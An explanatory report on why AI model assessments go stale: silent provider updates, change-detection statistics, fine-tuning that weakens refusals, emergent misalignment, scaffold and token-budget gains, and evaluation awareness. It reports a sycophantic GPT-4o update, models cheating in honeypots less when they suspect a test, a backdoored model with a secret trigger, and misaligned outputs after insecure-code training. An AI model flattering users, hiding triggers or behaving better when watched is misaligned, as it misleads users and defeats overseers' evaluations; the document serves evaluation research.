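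Chen and colleagues' revised study, which produced the figures in the table, added 500 composite numbers. But even a score of 84% does not show that the March version could test for primes. The researchers drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A rule that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30 to rule out such shortcuts. The June version called almost every number composite, so it was bound to score about 50%. (The paper puts the share at 99.7%, but the two figures it adds, 49.9% and 48.8%, make 98.7%.)

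Anyone who monitors a model should use questions that don't all have the same right answer and record which mistakes the model makes. If its score falls, they should try other instructions before concluding that it has lost an ability. In June, GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply on the prime-number task shrank from 638 characters to about four.

Deployers can no longer assume that an update under the same name has changed only a model's behaviour, because developers now also use reinforcement learning after pretraining to make models much better at solving problems. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably expected abilities to stay largely the same between updates, because abilities came from pretraining, which was too expensive to repeat, while fine-tuning was cheap and mostly changed behaviour. They also stressed that a change in behaviour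 alone can break a product.

Newer models also drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), by Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan, describes a study from the same year in which Kirgis and co-authors tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

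### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

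By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT's users had used three configurations under one name: the old model, the new one, and the new one with different instructions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

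Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that decided whether to release a model measured it. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call".

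The trial with users was a poor check for sycophancy because people often like being agreed with, so they can rate a sycophantic model highly. A company that used GPT-4o in its own product and tracked only customer satisfaction could have missed the problem for the same reason. OpenAI also didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A rule that requires notice only of changes the provider considers important would not have required notice of this update.

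### Anthropic's serving faults

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how some of the company's models gave worse answers in August and September 2025 because of faults in the systems that ran them.

On 5 August, Anthropic began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread work across servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misdirected. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too, so some people had persistent trouble while others saw nothing unusual.

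The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some programmers received code with obvious errors.

The third fault involved numerical precision. Anthropic's models calculated the probability of each next token with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. The token ranked most likely could then differ between steps, and the best token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. It removed the workaround in August, believing that it had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

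Anthropic began releasing a fix for the routing fault on 4 September. It finished on its own service and Google's cloud platform by 16 September, and on Amazon's by 18 September. Its tests had missed the decline that users reported, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them. Anthropic also released changes to small "canary" groups first, but admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. In its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer who criticised Anthropic for responding mainly with more evaluations and for an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces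 of code).

The routing fault was hard to see at first because it affected so few requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, a test of 100 requests has a 45% chance of missing the faulty servers entirely. Even if every misrouted request got a wrong answer, the average score would fall by less than one percentage point.

The platform through which customers used the model also mattered. On Amazon's platform, misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic, while on Google's they stayed below 0.0004%. Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish changes over time from differences between copies of the same system at one time, and Anthropic's customers experienced both. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 through Google could have missed a problem that was affecting thousands of people elsewhere.

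### Comparing samples of answers

An outsider cannot inspect the weights of a private model but can ask it the same questions again. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this into a statistical test. The tester collects many reference answers to a fixed set of prompts, for example from the same service a month earlier, and then collects new answers to the same prompts. The test measures how much the two sets differ and estimates how often a difference at least that large would occur if nothing had changed.

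The test measures the difference by counting how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. Suppose each answer has 50 tokens. Two old answers match in 12 positions on average, two new answers match in 14, and an old and a new answer match in 10. The test adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third, which gives 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. An unchanged model should give a result close to zero.

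To find out whether a result of 6 could be due to chance, the tester randomly shuffles the "old" and "new" labels among the answers and repeats the calculation. If only eight of 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gao and colleagues set the test to give a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing had changed. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, its median power was 77.4%, so it typically had about a three-in-four chance of detecting that they had lowered a model's precision or added a hidden watermark to its text. It was weak at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was trained on computer code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia.

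A bank that ran this test every week would get two or three false alarms a year. It could run the test twice with separate samples before acting, but then it would miss more changes.

| Rule | False alarms when nothing has changed | Detection of a typical change |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 77% |
| Two tests, alarm if either is positive | 10% | 95% |
| Two tests, alarm only if both are positive | 0.25% | 60% |

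These figures assume that the two tests are independent, so the bank needs two separate sets of answers from the old version. It has to collect both before a change, because it may not be able to query the old version afterwards.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that ran Meta's openly available Llama models. They compared each service with the weights Meta had published, using a false-alarm rate of 1%, and found that 11 differed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. Outsiders have no published weights for a private model, so they can check only whether the service has changed since they first sampled it.

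Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one, and Gao and colleagues' test uses only the drawn tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities themselves, which some services report. With a one-token prompt and a one-token answer, its method can detect a single step of fine-tuning at a fraction of the cost of earlier methods, but it doesn't work on services that don't report the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also aims to reduce the cost of repeated checks, and its experiments include live services.

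*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models. The service that one reseller sold as GPT-5 answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official one. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts tried.

A test can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If an auditor had collected 250 answers from Sonnet 4 in early August 2025, only about two would have come from the wrong servers, compared with about 40 during the worst hour, on 31 August.

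### When a difference matters

A test that detects one step of fine-tuning will also detect many changes that make no practical difference, and it can detect repairs too. When Anthropic replaced its faulty shortcut with an exact method, the fix may have slightly changed which tokens the models considered. A sensitive enough test could therefore have raised an alarm both when the fault appeared and when Anthropic fixed it.

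Gao and colleagues found that their measure of distance between two services only moderately predicted the difference in the services' scores on a coding test, accounting for about 39% of the variation (R² = 0.392). Some services produced very different text but had similar scores, often because they failed in different ways. Distance could be an even weaker predictor of risk, since a model might write about Wikipedia topics exactly as before but answer one kind of dangerous request that it used to refuse.

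Some changes also make a model safer. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 sensitive questions using a popular trick for getting round safety rules, it answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. The bank would want to know about that change but would have little reason to switch the assistant off.

Kaplan proposes directly measuring safety-related behaviour. His questions test whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. He first compares two samples from the same model to see how much they differ by chance. He then trains models on known amounts of harmful advice to find how large a change must be for the test to detect it. With a modest number of questions, the test reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points. When it finds no change, he reports how large a change it could have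 missed.

Kaplan also found that a harmful change in a model can be visible at one setting and not at another. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. He studied only two small open models and changed them deliberately, so the result may not apply to large commercial ones. Still, a deployer whose provider lowers the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in March 2026, has reason to repeat its safety tests at the new setting.

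The bank could use a cheap comparison of answers as an alarm. When the comparison detects a change, the bank would rerun the more expensive tests it uses before switching to a new version. It should also run these tests from time to time without an alarm, since the comparison will miss some changes.

### What providers promise

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, even those it considered subtle, and to explain their known limitations. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve customers. The Claude Code problems seven months later came from a different part of the service, but Anthropic's internal tests again failed at first to reproduce what users reported. Anthropic then promised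 to test every change to Claude Code's system instructions on each model, release riskier changes gradually, and explain product decisions through a new account for developers.

These promises should make silent changes rarer, but none gives customers a fixed notice period or guarantees how long an old version will remain available. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months in 2023, so customers had to keep moving to new ones. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Assurance* that customers still do not control when models are updated or retired. They work for the software consultancy Thoughtworks and advise companies to rerun a fixed set of tests continuously, not only when they release a product.

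A more useful promise would be to keep a public log of which part of the service changed, when, and on which platforms. Customers could load it into their inventories and set their own rules for which entries need attention, instead of reading a notice about every small repair.

An experiment could show how much deployers can rely on such a log and how much they need outside tests. For a year, a provider would keep a sealed record of every change to a model's weights, instructions, filters, precision, serving software and routing. Outside testers who did not know the dates of the changes would sample the service every day and record each time they suspected one. The provider and the testers would also run the same safety tests before and after each change.

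They could then open the record and count the changes the testers missed, the changes that altered a safety result, and the false alarms. They should also investigate alarms with no matching entry, since the provider may have introduced a fault without knowing it. A deployer could reasonably base its triggers on its own sampling if the testers caught nearly every change that affected safety. If they missed many, the deployer would need binding notice from the provider, and a fixed review date for changes that neither the deployer nor the provider noticed.

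## How much do fine-tuning and new tools change a model already assessed?

The bank knows when it changes its own assistant without needing a statistical test, but it still has to work out how much of the earlier assessment applies. An assessment covers what a model can do and what it refuses to do. Fine-tuning mostly affects what it refuses to do, while tools, longer reasoning and better scaffolds mostly add to what it can do.

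### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training survives later fine-tuning. They wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and put them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat before and after fine-tuning, with the same standing instructions each time. GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

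Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 openly harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. That result is about people who want to remove the safeguards. For an ordinary deployer, the more worrying results came from training models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and on LLaVA-Instruct, a similar collection for pictures. The models went through each collection once.

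| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Requests about malware and fraud were among the worst affected. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to Alpaca brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

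Both models are long out of date, but researchers still find the effect in newer ones. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compares general models with their medical versions. It reports that the safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger Qwen3-32B. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made one family of models consistently safer, though it made three others less safe.

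A deployer that tests only the skills it trained the model for can easily miss that fine-tuning has made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused in a standard test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

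General safety tests can also miss a problem. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate in general safety tests fell by only four points. When they tried to get it to break fair-lending rules, it never refused, and 95.8% of its answers gave reasons such as the applicant's sex or religion. But the original model was already unfit for the job, since it had refused only 8.3% of these requests and given such reasons in 66.7% of its answers. The percentages would fit a test of just 24 prompts. If that was the size, the fall in refusals from two to none could be chance, but the rise in answers with biased reasons from 16 to 23 is less likely to be chance.

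The researchers in those studies fine-tuned the models themselves, whereas *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested versions that other people had published. Eight variants of a small Llama model scored on average 4.9 points lower for safety than Meta's official chat version. One of the eight is the original model from before Meta's chat training, and without it the average loss is 3.1 points. Six of the other seven were less safe than the official version and one was safer, though four of the seven gave safer answers to requests for help with cyberattacks. The variants of a Qwen model showed no average loss of safety. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages do not describe a typical downloaded model.

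The bank might rely on a separate filter to catch whatever its model no longer refuses. If it also fine-tunes the filter, it has to test the filter too. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning safety-filter models on harmless data raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%.

### Insecure code and unrelated conversations

Weaker refusals matter only when someone makes a harmful request. In 2025 Betley and co-authors described a different problem, which they called emergent misalignment. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour may also behave badly in unrelated conversations. Nature published the work in January 2026.

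Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws, according to the Nature Asia press notice *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans.

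Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original cannot show whether the misalignment came from the flaws in the training code or from fine-tuning itself. Betley and co-authors therefore also trained models on secure code, and these did not become misaligned. When they kept the insecure code but presented it as teaching material, most of the effect disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The apparent purpose of the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself.

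The 20% figure overstates how often the model misbehaved, because it comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the finding that training GPT-4o on insecure code makes it more misaligned, then looked for the same effect in 12 open models. They trained each model on secure and on insecure code, repeated the training with a second random seed, and compared the results on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became clearly more misaligned from insecure code in both runs. Three others did so in only one run, so a single test of a single training run can mislead.

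Researchers disagree about why training a model to behave badly on one task can make it behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives evidence that general bad behaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for a model to learn than bad behaviour on only one task. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* instead emphasises a persona already in the model that the narrow training brings out.

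Some attempts at prevention have worked. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that most learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned elsewhere. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the wider misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent it without losing more than 10% of the skill, probably because the training was so close to what the test measured. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reduces wider misalignment by blocking a few internal features during fine-tuning. Changing the text used in pretraining did not help in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

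Other remedies may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests three: mixing in harmless data, training the model on good behaviour afterwards, and adding instructions to the training examples to keep the bad behaviour from spreading. Each could make a model look safe in ordinary tests, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. A deployer that retests a fine-tuned model should therefore write some of the test prompts in the style of the fine-tuning examples.

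### More ability from the same weights

A model can also become more capable without further training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five ways to improve a finished model: tools, better prompts, scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The first four can work without changing the model's weights, although some of the tools reviewed also needed fine-tuning.

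Compute-equivalent gain compares these methods by how many times more training computation a model would need to perform as well without them. For example, if a model trained with an amount of computation C scores 60% with a search tool, and a model without the tool would need 5C to reach 60%, the gain is 5. Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests. This required no training but made the model ten times as expensive to run. When a method did require fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

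A gain of 5 is larger than the fourfold rise in effective compute that used to trigger a full assessment at Anthropic. A customer could therefore improve a model in one area as much as extra training that would have made Anthropic test it again. But a tool such as a calculator improves a model's arithmetic and little else, whereas more training tends to help with everything. Davidson and colleagues also took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate.

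Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so the first assessment captures much of the gain from these methods. Giving the model more time still adds to that gain. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised each model's token limit per task well above the usual level and let it submit an answer more than once.

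| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

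The gains in software were small partly because the usual limits were generous. The large gains are uncertain, since the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems and results differed widely between models. The scoring also favoured the models, because one correct submission was enough however many wrong ones came before it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they were not. Attackers often get such feedback, since they can see whether a break-in worked.

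McFadyen and colleagues also used results from hacking puzzles, where all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models usually scored higher when they had a large token budget. An evaluator who keeps the same token limit every year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

Even small changes to a scaffold can matter. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction to an AI agent, encouraging it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple program then reminded it of its goal and told it to continue. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unexplained rules, rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. On practical command-line tasks, the effects were small and mixed. The new version used more tokens, so part of the gain may have come from extra work.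 In another test, agents based on GPT-5.5 did worse on a final maze when they first practised on seven tutorial mazes.

An assessor should therefore record the token limit next to every capability score, along with the tools and scaffold.

### Who can see the change

If the bank uses a model through the developer's interface, the developer keeps the weights and can monitor requests, limit the number of tokens and close an account. Apart from the developer's own updates, the main changes come from the bank's tools and scaffold. The developer may see little of what those tools do inside the bank's systems, so the bank is in the best position to assess those changes.

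Some developers also offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model on its own computers and gives the customer access to the result. The developer can inspect the data and compare the new model with the original before anyone uses it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) assigns this job to an AI auditor, which examines the data and both models and rates the risk from 0 to 10.

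Neither screening the training data nor testing the finished model is enough by itself. In 2023 OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used, and screening cannot prevent harmless data from weakening refusals. Tests can miss harmful behavior that has been deliberately hidden. Qi and colleagues trained one model whose harmfulness rate was 4.2% in the normal test but 63.3% when a request contained a secret phrase. They also found that existing law gave no clear answer on who would be liable if a customer's fine-tuning removed the developer's safeguards and someone was harmed.

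Once a developer releases a model's weights for download, anyone can fine-tune a copy, combine it with another model or run it with a new scaffold, and the developer can neither monitor nor recall the copies. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Many users lack the skill or motive to do this, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, but they can download a version that someone else has altered.

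The developer therefore has to do its most important assessment before release, and that assessment has to cover modified versions of the model too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider the full range of variants others might make, and treats testing the model's capabilities after malicious fine-tuning as necessary. The released version's refusal rate matters little for misuse, because a determined person could remove the refusals. The developer needs to know what that person could then do with the model.

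Developers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls careful selection of training data a leading method. It reports that the best techniques for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Tools and scaffolds developed after a model's release also work with weights that people have already downloaded. A developer can retest an old model with a new scaffold and warn its users, but it cannot withdraw the copies. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer to allow for such future improvements. For a downloadable model, the buffer has to last as long as people use the model, whereas for a model behind an interface it only has to last until the next assessment.

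### The case against retesting every variant

Most fine-tuning has a narrow purpose, such as matching a house style or sorting invoices better, so a full assessment after every such change would be very wasteful. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 tagged variants of four small models. Running their 12,538 test prompts on each variant would produce about 34 million answers to score, most of them from models that hardly anyone uses.

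The evidence supports much of this objection. General knowledge and reasoning scores fell in all the Llama variants that Han and Takahashi tested, so fine-tuning had not made the models more capable overall. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a lower refusal rate as a sign that a model has acquired new dangerous knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a model on invoices has little reason to repeat the tests for weapons knowledge, though it would have more reason if the data concerned a dangerous subject, such as chemistry or software flaws.

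The objection applies much less to a short test of refusals. Suppose a company puts 50 harmful requests to its fine-tuned model and investigates if it gets seven or more harmful answers. If the model still gave harmful answers at GPT-3.5 Turbo's original rate of 5.5%, the test would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the rate rose to 31.8%, as it did after training on Alpaca, the test would catch the change more than 99% of the time. Smaller changes take many more requests to detect. The company would need about 680 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 90% to 85%.

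Deciding from the training record alone would take even less work, but there is no reliable rule for doing so yet. The amount of training is a poor guide, because refusals dropped sharply within five training steps in experiments cited by *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026). The content of the data matters, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work that traced most of the damage to an identifiable subset of harmless-looking examples. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found more damage from sets of very similar examples, but *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that simple measures of similarity predict the damage poorly.

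Training settings matter too. Qi and colleagues generally found more damage at higher learning rates, which make each adjustment to the weights larger. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk by using conservative learning rates. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety measurements after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

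### A study that could produce a rule

Researchers could look for a usable rule by making several hundred variants of current models of different sizes. They would vary the subject and amount of training data, the learning rate, the tools, the scaffold and the token limit, and train each fine-tuned variant more than once. They would pair each harmful dataset with a matching harmless one, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

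Each variant would go through a short test and a full assessment. The short test would include general harmful requests, requests from the variant's own field, prompts that resemble its training data, and a few difficult tasks at a high token limit. Before seeing any results, the researchers would define a material change, for example a rise of five percentage points in harmful answers or a capability score above the developer's alarm level. This would be a technical definition, and lawmakers could choose whether to adopt it.

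They would use some of the variants to design a rule based on the change record and the short test, and the rest to check it. If the held-back variants included 59 material changes and the rule caught them all, they could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 5% of such changes. If one variant in five changed materially, they would need to hold back about 300 variants to get 59 material changes. They should also count the unnecessary full assessments the rule triggered, since a rule that always required one would miss nothing.

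The rule might turn out to be as simple as running the short test after any fine-tuning and repeating the capability tests after any new tool or a tenfold rise in the token limit. Researchers would have to recheck it on each new generation of models, because misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code was strongest in the largest models and newer models make better use of extra tokens.

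## Do test results hold once a model is in use?

Even if the bank keeps its assistant on the exact version it tested, with the same instructions and no new tools, the assistant could behave differently with customers than it did in the tests. Customers ask about subjects the tests didn't cover, people and other software respond to its answers in ways the tests didn't include, and the model may be able to tell when it is being tested.

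### Different questions

An average test score depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a bank's assistant gets 1% of questions about fees and lost cards wrong, and 12% of questions about disputed payments. In the bank's test set, 10% of questions are about disputes, so the overall error rate is 2.1%. After launch, customers look up fees themselves, and disputes make up 35% of the assistant's conversations. The error rate is now about 4.9%, although the model has not changed. The bank can correct for this by recording what customers ask and weighting its test results to match, as long as the test set has enough questions on each subject.

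Weighting does not help with rare failures. If the assistant reveals another customer's details once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 400 conversations has only a 4% chance of catching it. A bank with 5,000 conversations a day would average one leak every two days.

### People and software that react

Suppose 4% of the drafts that the hospital's nurses check contain a serious error. In the first month the nurses catch 90% of these, so 0.4% of replies reach patients with a serious error. A year later the nurses trust the assistant more and catch only 60%, so 1.6% do. Repeating the original test would not detect this increase, because the model's own error rate is still 4%. The hospital would have to measure how many errors remain after the nurses have checked the model's drafts.

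Other software can have a similar effect, as some customers may let an AI agent deal with the bank for them. If the bank's assistant grants a forbidden request once in 200 attempts, a person who gives up after three attempts has a 1.5% chance of success, while an agent that rewords the request 200 times has a 63% chance. Testers who try each request once or twice would badly underestimate that risk.

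### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the first systematic measurement of it, which Needham and co-authors made in 2025. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which transcripts came from tests.

They scored the answers using AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

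Li and colleagues then measured 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After reading a transcript, each model answered up to five questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. They chose each model's questions separately because a fixed set had understated some scores by up to 0.08. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. Size also seems to matter, as *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger open models were better at detecting tests.

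The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 is a poor measure of progress, since the two studies used different transcripts and questions. Writing style also affects the scores. About 11% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed depended on which model had written the answers, and every judge found Claude's answers the most like real use.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked directly is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

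In one set of experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower limits on how often the models recognised a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using only a model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 on all six models studied.

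### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model's test results can be accurate even if it recognises every test, provided it behaves the same way in real use. Suppose instead that a model cheats on 40% of programming tasks it takes to be real and on 5% of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 15% of real tasks for tests. It will cheat on 12% of the test tasks (0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 40%) but on about 35% of the real ones (0.15 × 5% + 0.85 × 40%).

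The gap of 23 percentage points is the product of two differences. The model suspects a test 65 points more often when it is being tested than when it is not, and that suspicion lowers its rate of cheating by 35 points (0.65 × 35 ≈ 23). If either difference were zero, the gap would disappear. EvalDetectBench measures only whether models recognise tests. To measure how suspicion affects behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same.

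A quick experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, comes close to this. It used a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

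The researcher calls the work very tentative. A model might read the added line as a hint to behave well, which would reduce cheating without changing what the model believed. Or Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the line, in which case 34% could be too low an estimate for real work. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. An assessor who relied on honeypots alone could easily overrate its honesty.

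Other researchers have altered models' internal signals instead of their prompts. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or removing the signals linked to test awareness changed safety-related behaviour. The task's wording stays the same, so a hint in the prompt cannot explain the change. But outsiders can't alter the internal signals of a private model.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document reporting the company's tests of the model, includes an automated audit of the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the scoring. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2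 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

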